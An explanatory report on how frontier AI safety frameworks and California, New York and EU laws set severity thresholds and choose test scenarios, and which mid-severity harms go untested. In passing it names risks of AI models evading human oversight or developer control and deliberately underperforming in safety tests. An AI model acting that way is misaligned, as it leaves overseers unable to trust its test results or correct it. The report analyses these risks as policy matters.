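# What AI safety tests leave unmeasured when they focus on catastrophes

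## How pre-release safety tests work and what counts as a mid-severity harm

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its frontier models for severe risks and what it will do with the results. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are three examples. Together they cover attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, major cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that escape human control or accelerate AI research itself.

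Developers have other policies for more ordinary harms such as bias, privacy breaches and misinformation. The frameworks add scrutiny only for the worst cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, says in its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that the frameworks usually address "a narrow subset of risks that are severe and irreversible".

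### Where the frameworks came from

The idea dates from 2023. That September, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, explained it in a primer, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A developer would state in advance which dangerous capabilities its current protections could handle. It would keep testing for capabilities beyond that limit, and if it found them, it would stop building or releasing stronger models until its protections had caught up. Anthropic's first policy, which credits ARC Evals with the approach, had taken effect a week earlier. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework before the end of the year.

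Part of the appeal was political, because people who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think the worry is premature can both accept a rule that applies only when a test finds something. METR added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" and admitted that nobody could yet promise tests that would catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Such promises, under which certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain capability, soon became known as "if-then commitments", the term used in the title of Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

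The frameworks openly focused on the most severe harms from the start. Anthropic (2023) described AI as posing a spectrum of risks, directed its commitments at the "more extreme end", and left misinformation, bias and toxicity to other teams and methods. The agreement that spread the frameworks through the industry had the same focus. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", to set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all.

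Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and four other signatories as having published none. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts the company frameworks among the foundations of California's and New York's frontier AI laws and of the European Union's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. Legal duties now reflect a decision about focus that a handful of companies made for a voluntary policy in 2023.

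### From a feared outcome to a release decision

A framework's tests begin with an outcome that the framework is meant to prevent. Analysts then work out how a model might contribute to that outcome. This is called threat modelling, and it comes from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and look for where AI would help, or start from something a model does well and ask who might abuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. The result is a reference scenario, which describes the kind of attack or accident that the developer will assume when it designs its evaluations. The scenario specifies the type of attacker, their level of skill and money, and the tasks at which the model could be useful.

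The developer derives a capability threshold from the scenario. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to lead to severe harm. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources uplift "in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm "at severe scale". Help with an attack unlike any of the scenarios therefore does not count towards the threshold, nor does help that adds harm only on a smaller scale.

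The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do or help someone do. Evaluators can't stage the feared attack, so they rely on proxies, measurements of one thing that serve as evidence about another. For example, they use a model's score on expert-written questions about laboratory work as evidence of what a person could achieve in a laboratory with the model's help. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance on every covered model, and can add slower "deep dives" such as probing by experts or studies in a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet new legal requirements, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do once people find better ways to use it. It adds that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has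 it.

If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It trains the model to decline certain requests, monitors conversations for signs of misuse, verifies users, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It then judges how much risk remains. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve a periodic Risk Report, in which the company must explain why the models' benefits justify their risks.

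Test results determine decisions less strictly than the phrase "if-then" suggests. Google may take into account that a rival's public model has the same capability and weaker protections, since another release would then add little risk. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures. The 2026 version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if one careful developer paused, careless ones might take the lead.

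For smaller harms, the more important case may be a model that reaches no threshold. Google deems such a model acceptable under the framework because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the scenarios in question. That inference is sensible for those scenarios, but it does not extend to harms that require less capability than the thresholds describe.

### Uplift and refusal

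Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. A refusal test measures whether the model declines a harmful request, not how much an answer would have helped.

To see how a refusal test differs from an uplift trial, suppose a developer has decided its model should not help anyone bake sourdough. In a refusal test, the developer sends the model a hundred questions about sourdough and counts how many it declines. In an uplift trial, the developer recruits two groups of beginners and gives both a kitchen, cookbooks and a search engine, but gives only one group the model. The developer then compares how many people in each group bake a decent loaf.

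Suppose the model answers all hundred questions but adds nothing to what the cookbooks say, and four in ten beginners succeed with or without it. It fails the refusal test completely, but its uplift is zero. Another model might refuse ninety-five of the questions and, in its five answers, explain the one step that beginners get wrong and cookbooks describe vaguely. Its refusal score is excellent, but if seven in ten beginners now succeed with the model and four in ten without it, its uplift is large.

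Developers use the two kinds of test for different purposes, and sometimes on different versions of a model. OpenAI runs its capability evaluations on a version that hardly ever refuses, to approximate what a determined adversary could extract. Google lists the refusal rate among its evidence that safeguards work once they are in place. Trials with beginners are slow and expensive, but developers do run them. METR reports that Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included uplift trials with novices as well as automated tests.

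Measured uplift depends on the baseline as well as the model. In 2023, Anthropic measured risk against what search engines and textbooks already offered. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is the tools that existed in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. If a developer instead compared its model with the rival models currently on the market, the measured uplift would shrink as the rivals improved, even though the world would be no safer. The Frontier Model Forum calls this danger "risk creep". It also notes that a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while others release similar models with fewer protections.

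### Harms in the middle

A mid-severity harm is a serious harm that a given framework leaves out. Serious harms include anything from one death or grave injury upwards, as well as costly disruptions. A framework may exclude a harm because it falls below the severity threshold, which is the number of victims or amount of damage needed for a harm to be in scope. It may also exclude a harm of any size because it matches none of the developer's scenarios.

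Whether a harm counts as mid-severity depends on the framework used. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or enormous economic damage, so an event that kills 200 people falls below its threshold. The same event is in scope under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths. Both frameworks can apply to the same model. The Frontier Governance Framework is newer but did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in announcing the newer one as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

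At least one developer, Google, has begun to define mid-severity harm. In April 2026 it added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that might lead to "significant but not severe" harm. One covers CBRN attacks and another covers models that could evade human oversight. Cyberattacks and manipulation don't have a lower tier yet. Google doesn't attach a number of victims to either "significant" or "severe", so outsiders can't tell where the middle band starts or stops.

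A company may still address harms that fall outside its framework. OpenAI writes that its wider safety work deals with many harms that don't meet the bar for its framework, and Anthropic points to its research on social effects and its Usage Policy, which customers must follow. But these harms don't go through the framework's process, in which the company sets a threshold in advance, evaluates the model's capability, and makes release depend on the result. How much the other work makes up for this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between harms.

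### Four meanings of "unmeasured"

People who call a harm unmeasured may mean any of four things, and the evidence needed to check the claim is different for each.

*Never tested* means that no one has run any evaluation that bears on the harm before release. A framework can permit this even for a danger it names, such as chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations, because the worst biological attacks would be worse than the worst chemical ones, and treats the results as indicators for both. A model could therefore be released without a separate chemical evaluation, though this does not show that any has been.

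A harm is *tested only for refusal* when evaluators measure how often the model declines to help but not how useful its help would be (the uplift). OpenAI handles nuclear weapons roughly this way. It checks whether its models decline dangerous requests, and explains that no one can fully study the development of such weapons outside a classified setting. This is a good reason, but anyone who relies on those checks still doesn't know the uplift.

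*Tested but not published* covers results that exist but that outsiders cannot see. The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to keep dangerous details from the public, but it promises to acknowledge each redaction. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, since a detailed account of what a model can contribute to a weapon could help an attacker. But outsiders cannot distinguish a test that a company keeps entirely secret from one that nobody ran, so the lack of a published result is weak evidence that no result exists. An auditor with full access could tell the two apart. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*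 (2026) reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that they sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

*Recorded only after harm occurs* describes harms that enter the record through incident reports, court cases, police work or the press. For some dangers, relying on such records is a deliberate choice. OpenAI argues that manipulation risks, such as covert campaigns to sway public opinion, may be better handled by monitoring after release than by evaluations before it. Its incident response plan draws on automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators and journalists. An advantage of these records over laboratory proxies is that they concern things that happened to actual people. But they contain only events that somebody noticed and connected with an AI model, and they come too late to protect the first victims.

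## Where the severity thresholds are set

AI developers and lawmakers set very different thresholds for catastrophic harm, and several give no figure. Three legal texts now address such harm alongside the companies' own frameworks. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act's definitions come from an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). In the European Union, developers of the most advanced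 models can meet some of their AI Act duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's rules on large-scale risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Framework or law | People harmed | Financial damage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The risk must meet five criteria |
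| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | A single incident, though the definition leaves room for other severe harms |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | "The most severe potential harms" |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | No figure | No figure | "Severe" harm, with a lower level for "significant" harm in some areas |
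| California's SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | A single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct by the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate text | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice, from the European Commission | No figure | No figure | Significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale |

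Among the documents that give figures, OpenAI's two differ the most. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, the number of deaths differs by a factor of 40 or more. The financial figures differ by a factor of at least 200.

### OpenAI's two figures

OpenAI put the higher figure in a footnote, where it explains that it chose "a high bar" so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The footnote sets no time limit and does not require that a single event cause all the harm.

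OpenAI uses the figure mainly to choose which areas to test. The capability thresholds within those areas don't mention a number of victims. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI associates this threshold with the risk that terrorist attacks become more likely and more frequent. Safeguards against such help should also hinder someone planning a smaller attack. The same is true of the High threshold in cybersecurity, which concerns models that let attackers automate and multiply existing kinds of attack.

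The framework can help protect against a mid-severity harm if that harm requires the same capability as a severe one, but not if it requires less.

The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower figure because OpenAI wrote it to satisfy laws such as California's. Its definition of systemic risk "includes" incidents with more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses, so smaller harms could in principle qualify. OpenAI's figure is slightly narrower than California's, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would exceed California's figure but not OpenAI's.

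In biology and chemistry, OpenAI has cut the number of deaths that define the risk by a factor of 40 or more, but the capability that its evaluators look for has hardly changed. The new document sorts models into three tiers. The first covers models that offer minimal advantage over public sources or minor uplift. The second repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, including its references to a novice and the tools of 2021, and the third closely follows that framework's Critical threshold.

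### Five criteria for a tracked category

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI measures capabilities in three Tracked Categories for each covered release: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

A harm below the numerical threshold in the footnote fails the *severe* criterion by definition, because OpenAI requires a threat model that leads to severe harm. It can also fail two other criteria that are defined in terms of severe harm. A risk is *plausible* if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway "for a severe harm", and *measurable* if tests can closely track the potential for that harm. A smaller harm would not count as plausible in this sense even if it had already happened many times and nobody disputed its cause.

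The *net new* criterion excludes outcomes that people could already bring about with existing tools, such as those of 2021. OpenAI judges whether the outcome was possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", so a harm that criminals have long been able to cause without AI could still count as new if AI made it much cheaper or put it within reach of less skilled people. An uplift trial could show whether this had happened, but the framework gives OpenAI no reason to run one for a harm already ruled out as not severe enough.

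The last criterion, *instantaneous or irremediable*, is easier to meet. It requires that people feel the damage immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it, which is true of a single death. It excludes harms that build up slowly while there is still time to correct them, and some of those are very large.

OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but need more study. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to underperform deliberately in safety tests. This list is also limited to capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm, so a risk that would kill too few people to count as severe is left off both lists, even if it is well understood, easy to measure and entirely new.

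### Anthropic's definition without a number

Anthropic explains in a footnote to its policy that it generally reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the gravest dangers of advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term "in its plain meaning" and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

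The policy's capability thresholds give a better idea of the scale. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". For known weapons, it refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and offers no comparison. A third threshold covers AI systems whose sabotage could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The last covers automated research that could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power.

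Anthropic's policy clearly covers a pandemic and almost certainly doesn't cover an incident with one victim, but a reader can't tell where between the two it starts to apply. Leaving out a number has some merit, since nothing important changes between the fiftieth victim and the fifty-first, and a company with a fixed figure may be tempted to argue about the count. But if Anthropic decided that a weapon capable of killing several hundred people was not catastrophic enough, nobody could point to a rule in the policy that it had broken.

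### Google's lower level

Google has gone furthest towards including mid-severity harm in its framework. Its Tracked Capability Levels for CBRN attacks and for evading oversight sit below the Critical Capability Levels for severe harm.

The two CBRN levels share the same attackers and reference scenarios and differ mainly in the scale of harm. The Critical level requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", while the lower one requires a material risk of attacks whose harm could be "significant but not severe". Google does not define "severe" or "significant", and in the glossary it added in version 3.1, it explains the lower level by repeating the phrase. It also does not explain how it uses "expected harm", which in statistics means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. On that reading, many modest attacks could add as much expected harm as one enormous attack.

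If a model reaches the new level, Google develops safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and releases the model outside the company only after an internal governance body finds that risk acceptable. Google uses the same early warning evaluations for this level as for its Critical levels. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy has a threshold defined by a lesser degree of harm.

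Google calls its lighter response to the lower level proportionate. Only Critical levels require a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Only Critical levels have alert thresholds, which warn the company that a model may soon reach them, and a recommended standard of security against theft of the model's weights. Google also says it aims to inform governments about an unmitigated risk to public safety, but only for models that have reached a Critical level.

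Google defines the lower level for evading oversight by the model's abilities, without reference to victims. A model reaches this level if it can discover and use details of its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use of the model.

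Google has only Critical levels for cyberattacks and manipulation. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it helps enough with "high impact" attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. It reaches the manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with severe results. Google says it may add further lower levels as its threat modelling develops.

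Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as acceptable for "significant or severe risk scenarios" alike. This is reasonable for CBRN attacks if the tests are good, since each degree of harm has its own level. But the framework currently has no level for cyberattacks that cause significant rather than severe harm, so a model could fall just short of the severe level, be treated as acceptable, and still be able to contribute to significant harm.

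In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher writing in a personal capacity called the update's lower levels good practice because they start the process of assessing and reducing a risk before it becomes severe. The researcher suggested that other companies consider something similar, but criticised Google for not explaining how a significant CBRN risk differs from a severe one in practice. The researcher also described the definition for evading oversight as "notably vague", although this is arguably the most important of the new levels to get right.

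The researcher criticizes the framework for not specifying when outside experts take part or what information they receive, and its new governance section for not identifying who can block a release. These gaps make the missing definition more serious because they leave Google's own staff to decide both what "significant" means and whether a model has reached that level.

### What the developers write about smaller harms

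All three companies say they deal with lesser risks elsewhere. OpenAI writes that its safety measures address "a broad spectrum of risks, including many with harms below this severity". Anthropic writes that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". Google says its framework complements wider practices "which address other risks in addition to the severe risks in scope".

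There is no reason to doubt that this work exists, but some of the three statements are easier to check than others. Anthropic names a policy and a research programme that readers can look up. OpenAI's word "many" means that some smaller harms may get no attention, and OpenAI doesn't identify which. Google refers to its practices as a whole.

### "A single incident" in California and New York

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in more detail than any of the company policies. In AGORA's copy, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

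- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. One exclusion covers information the public can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Others cover lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as lost property.

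The definition changed while the bill was before the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, records a threshold of more than 100 people and allows the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". In the committee's second analysis, for a September hearing, the figure had fallen to 50 and only the words "single incident" remained.

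These two changes work in opposite directions. One event that seriously injures 70 people meets the final definition's figure but would have fallen short of July's. If twelve connected events each seriously injured ten people, someone could have argued under the July text that the series was a scheme or course of conduct with 120 victims, which was above the threshold. Under the final text, each event has ten victims and falls far below the threshold, unless a court accepts that all twelve were one incident. That argument remains possible because SB 53 doesn't define "incident", even though lawmakers removed wording that clearly covered a series.

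The final version also covers fewer kinds of cyberattack. The July text applied to a model with the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law applies only if the model carries out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, or if the model has evaded someone's control. If a person directs the attack and the model helps, the risk falls outside the definition, even if the attack causes many billions of dollars in damage. Assistance with CBRN weapons still counts. Lowering the $1 billion threshold would not bring AI-assisted cyberattacks within the definition unless lawmakers also changed its description of the model's conduct.

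According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's supporters had narrowed it "in several significant ways" to address opposition. These changes included dropping a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030 and raising the annual revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's list includes narrower definitions but not the lower threshold for the number of victims, which on its own made the law broader.

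SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a large developer's published framework has to cover and which risk assessments the company must summarise when it releases a model. The law doesn't require a model to pass any particular test. A developer may set several tiers of thresholds and may also test for smaller harms. The law defines reportable incidents separately, and some of those definitions set no minimum number of victims. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. That review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

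New York's law changed in a similar way. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses California's "catastrophic risk" instead. The New York State Senate text has the same figures, the same three kinds of conduct and the same reference to a single incident as California's law. The figures are somewhat more likely to be revised in New York, because from 2028 a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to any part of the act.

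### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU Code of Practice sets no minimum number of victims for a risk to count as systemic. The European Commission lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Other features also count in favour, such as speed, irreversibility, a tendency to set off further harms, and growth with the number of users.

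This approach can include harms that the American laws leave out. Developers must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include public mental health, privacy and non-consensual intimate images. A single incident of this kind may affect only one person and would not come near 50 victims, but the harm can spread as more people use the model.

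The Code also has a stricter test than the American laws for which risks count. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so if older or weaker models can contribute to a serious harm just as well, a developer could conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must always assess four risks, whether or not they pass this test: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The European Commission text describes the CBRN risk as that of enabling "attacks or accidents" and sets no minimum size, so a developer that follows the Code can't leave a chemical attack out of its assessment simply because it would kill fewer than 50 people.

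A developer can still decide that the risk is acceptable. Developers following the Code have to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four systemic risks it makes compulsory, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They choose where the tiers begin and justify the choice to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the company's public summary under the Code, uses CBRN tiers adapted from its Preparedness Framework. It lists only the four compulsory systemic risks, with no separate category for mental health, privacy or any of the Code's other examples.

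## How test scenarios are chosen and what they leave out

Developers test their models against only a few scenarios, so a harm can be large enough to fall under a developer's framework and still go untested. They narrow the scenarios in several steps: from all risks to a fixed list of categories, from CBRN weapons to biological ones, from biological weapons to epidemic disease, and from all possible attackers to novices acting alone. The public evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

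### From all risks to a short list

SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, has studied the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

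Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas, usually some combination of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Few explain why they left out the rest, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but neither explains why the excluded risks don't meet them. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because, it says, studies of these risks use immature methods. That may justify distrusting a test result, but it is a poor reason to leave a risk out, since the methods are unlikely to mature if developers don't try them.

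Companies scored even lower on committing to look for risks outside the known categories. Nine got 0%, and the other three got at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of them describes a process for finding such risks. OpenAI once had a workstream for adding new categories in the trial version of its framework, where it acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

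A company may do more than it writes in its framework. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, for example, but Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, because a paper may record an experiment that the company has since dropped. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic and Google have published new versions of their frameworks since the assessment.

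For mid-severity harms, the unexplained exclusions probably matter more than the failure to look for new risks. People have poisoned each other for thousands of years, so companies don't need a special process to identify poisoning as a risk.

The choice of scenarios further limits what the tests cover within each category, and outsiders can seldom see which ones were chosen. SaferAI's researchers found that only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. No company publishes the probability or severity scores that would show why it chose one scenario over another. Google's wording has become less specific. Version 2.0 of its framework described its CBRN threshold in terms of help with "dual-use scientific protocols", and version 3.0 replaced this with "uplift in reference scenarios". A reader of the newer version can't check whether those scenarios include a given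 type of attack. Google has good reason to keep the details of the scenarios secret, but a list of the broad types of attack would reveal little to an attacker.

A scenario can also combine many smaller harms. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent includes widespread economic damage to people or companies from large-scale fraud and scams, even though each victim's loss might be modest.

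### From CBRN weapons to biology

OpenAI's recent system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models, show that it uses biological evaluations as the indicator for chemistry too. The "Biological and Chemical Capabilities" part of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities, but none devoted to chemical ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", and none of their titles refers to chemistry. OpenAI evaluated the model on medicinal chemistry, but as one of its beneficial capabilities. The titles are only a rough guide to what the tests contain, and OpenAI may run chemical tests that it doesn't publish.

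Anthropic tests chemistry directly, though less than biology. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports five automated evaluations relevant to chemical and biological weapons, all of them biological. Anthropic tests chemistry through human experts, who probe the model and rate its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it a 0. When experts disagree this much, a repeatable automated test would be a useful check on their ratings.

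Nuclear and radiological weapons have also become less prominent in Anthropic's thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds reproduces Anthropic's wording from that time, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The corresponding thresholds in the Mythos 5.1 card name only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may still test for the other two under a different heading.

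Older cards also emphasised biology. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight companies had published by June 13, 2025, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They counted ten biological tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Benchmarks, which they define as closed questions marked automatically, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 80% of Google's and 50% of OpenAI's. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had run such tests.

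Some testing in 2025 did cover chemistry. Ho and Berg plot results from Google's model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 408 chemistry questions, which belong to a larger set that also has 1,273 biology questions. They doubt that the set reveals much about real-world risk, since many of its biology and chemistry questions resemble those in a science quiz.

By late 2026, developers had added more ambitious tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three that he hadn't seen before. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it develops new methods for computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out without human help. These tests are closer to real research than a quiz is, but they add to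 the testing of biology, not chemistry.

### From biology to epidemic disease

Much of the biological testing concerns viruses. Four of the five automated evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card involve them, and Ho and Berg considered a virology test the most informative of the three benchmarks developers used most often. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Virology tests don't necessarily measure pandemic risk, but the developers' stated priorities also suggest a focus on pandemics. Anthropic writes that it focuses primarily on risks "that carry catastrophic consequences", and its policy uses COVID-19 as a comparison for new weapons.

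Developers answer the criticism that this is too narrow by saying that the worst case must come first. OpenAI gives this reason for putting biology ahead of chemistry. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues make a fuller version of the argument about models trained on biological data in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, published in PLOS Computational Biology in 2025. They argue that evaluators would struggle to test for every possible accident or misuse, however limited its consequences, and should begin with capabilities that could lead to pandemics. A disease that spreads can overwhelm a health system and force governments into severe containment measures, whereas agents that don't spread are "self-limited", even if they endanger large groups of people.

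Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that prioritizing the worst case departs from traditional biosafety practice, which focuses more on common, less serious accidents. They also count pandemic-like events in animals, plants and the environment as worst cases, so a developer that tested only for human epidemics would test for less than they recommend.

The argument for testing for catastrophes first is convincing, but it doesn't justify testing only for them. A company that has tested several generations of models for the worst case has had time to start testing for other harms.

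In a TIME magazine essay, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that pandemic viruses are "not an adequate proxy for other threats". They want separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread, because the technical steps are different. They also complain that companies publish tests for help with pandemics without detailing whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. The chemistry ratings in Anthropic's September card are a partial exception.

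Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores a chemical attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". If so, tests for smaller attacks would also help prevent the largest ones. Their suspicion is plausible, but they give no example of an attacker who moved from chemical to biological weapons.

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, discusses AI agents that plan and run scientific work with software or robots. These agents are increasingly good at long, structured tasks but still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and unexpected problems, so they don't help all attackers equally. The paper recommends shifting near-term concern towards groups that can combine agents with suitable facilities, and towards "some agricultural misuse pathways".

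Anthropic used a crop disease in one evaluation of Mythos 5.1, but the task was defensive. Five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly better on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise, but the exercise didn't measure how much the model could help someone harm agriculture.

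### From all attackers to the novice

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported full consensus that developers should measure how much a model helps low-skilled people develop biological weapons, but no full consensus on any other point about attackers. Hersman and Nelson think the field has become too attached to the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and organised terrorist groups.

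The published thresholds cover several kinds of actor. Anthropic's covers "individuals or groups" with a basic technical education, and Meta's refers to "small cells". By 2025, several companies also had a second threshold for experts. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes help that lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and Anthropic at that time had a threshold for state programmes with moderate resources.

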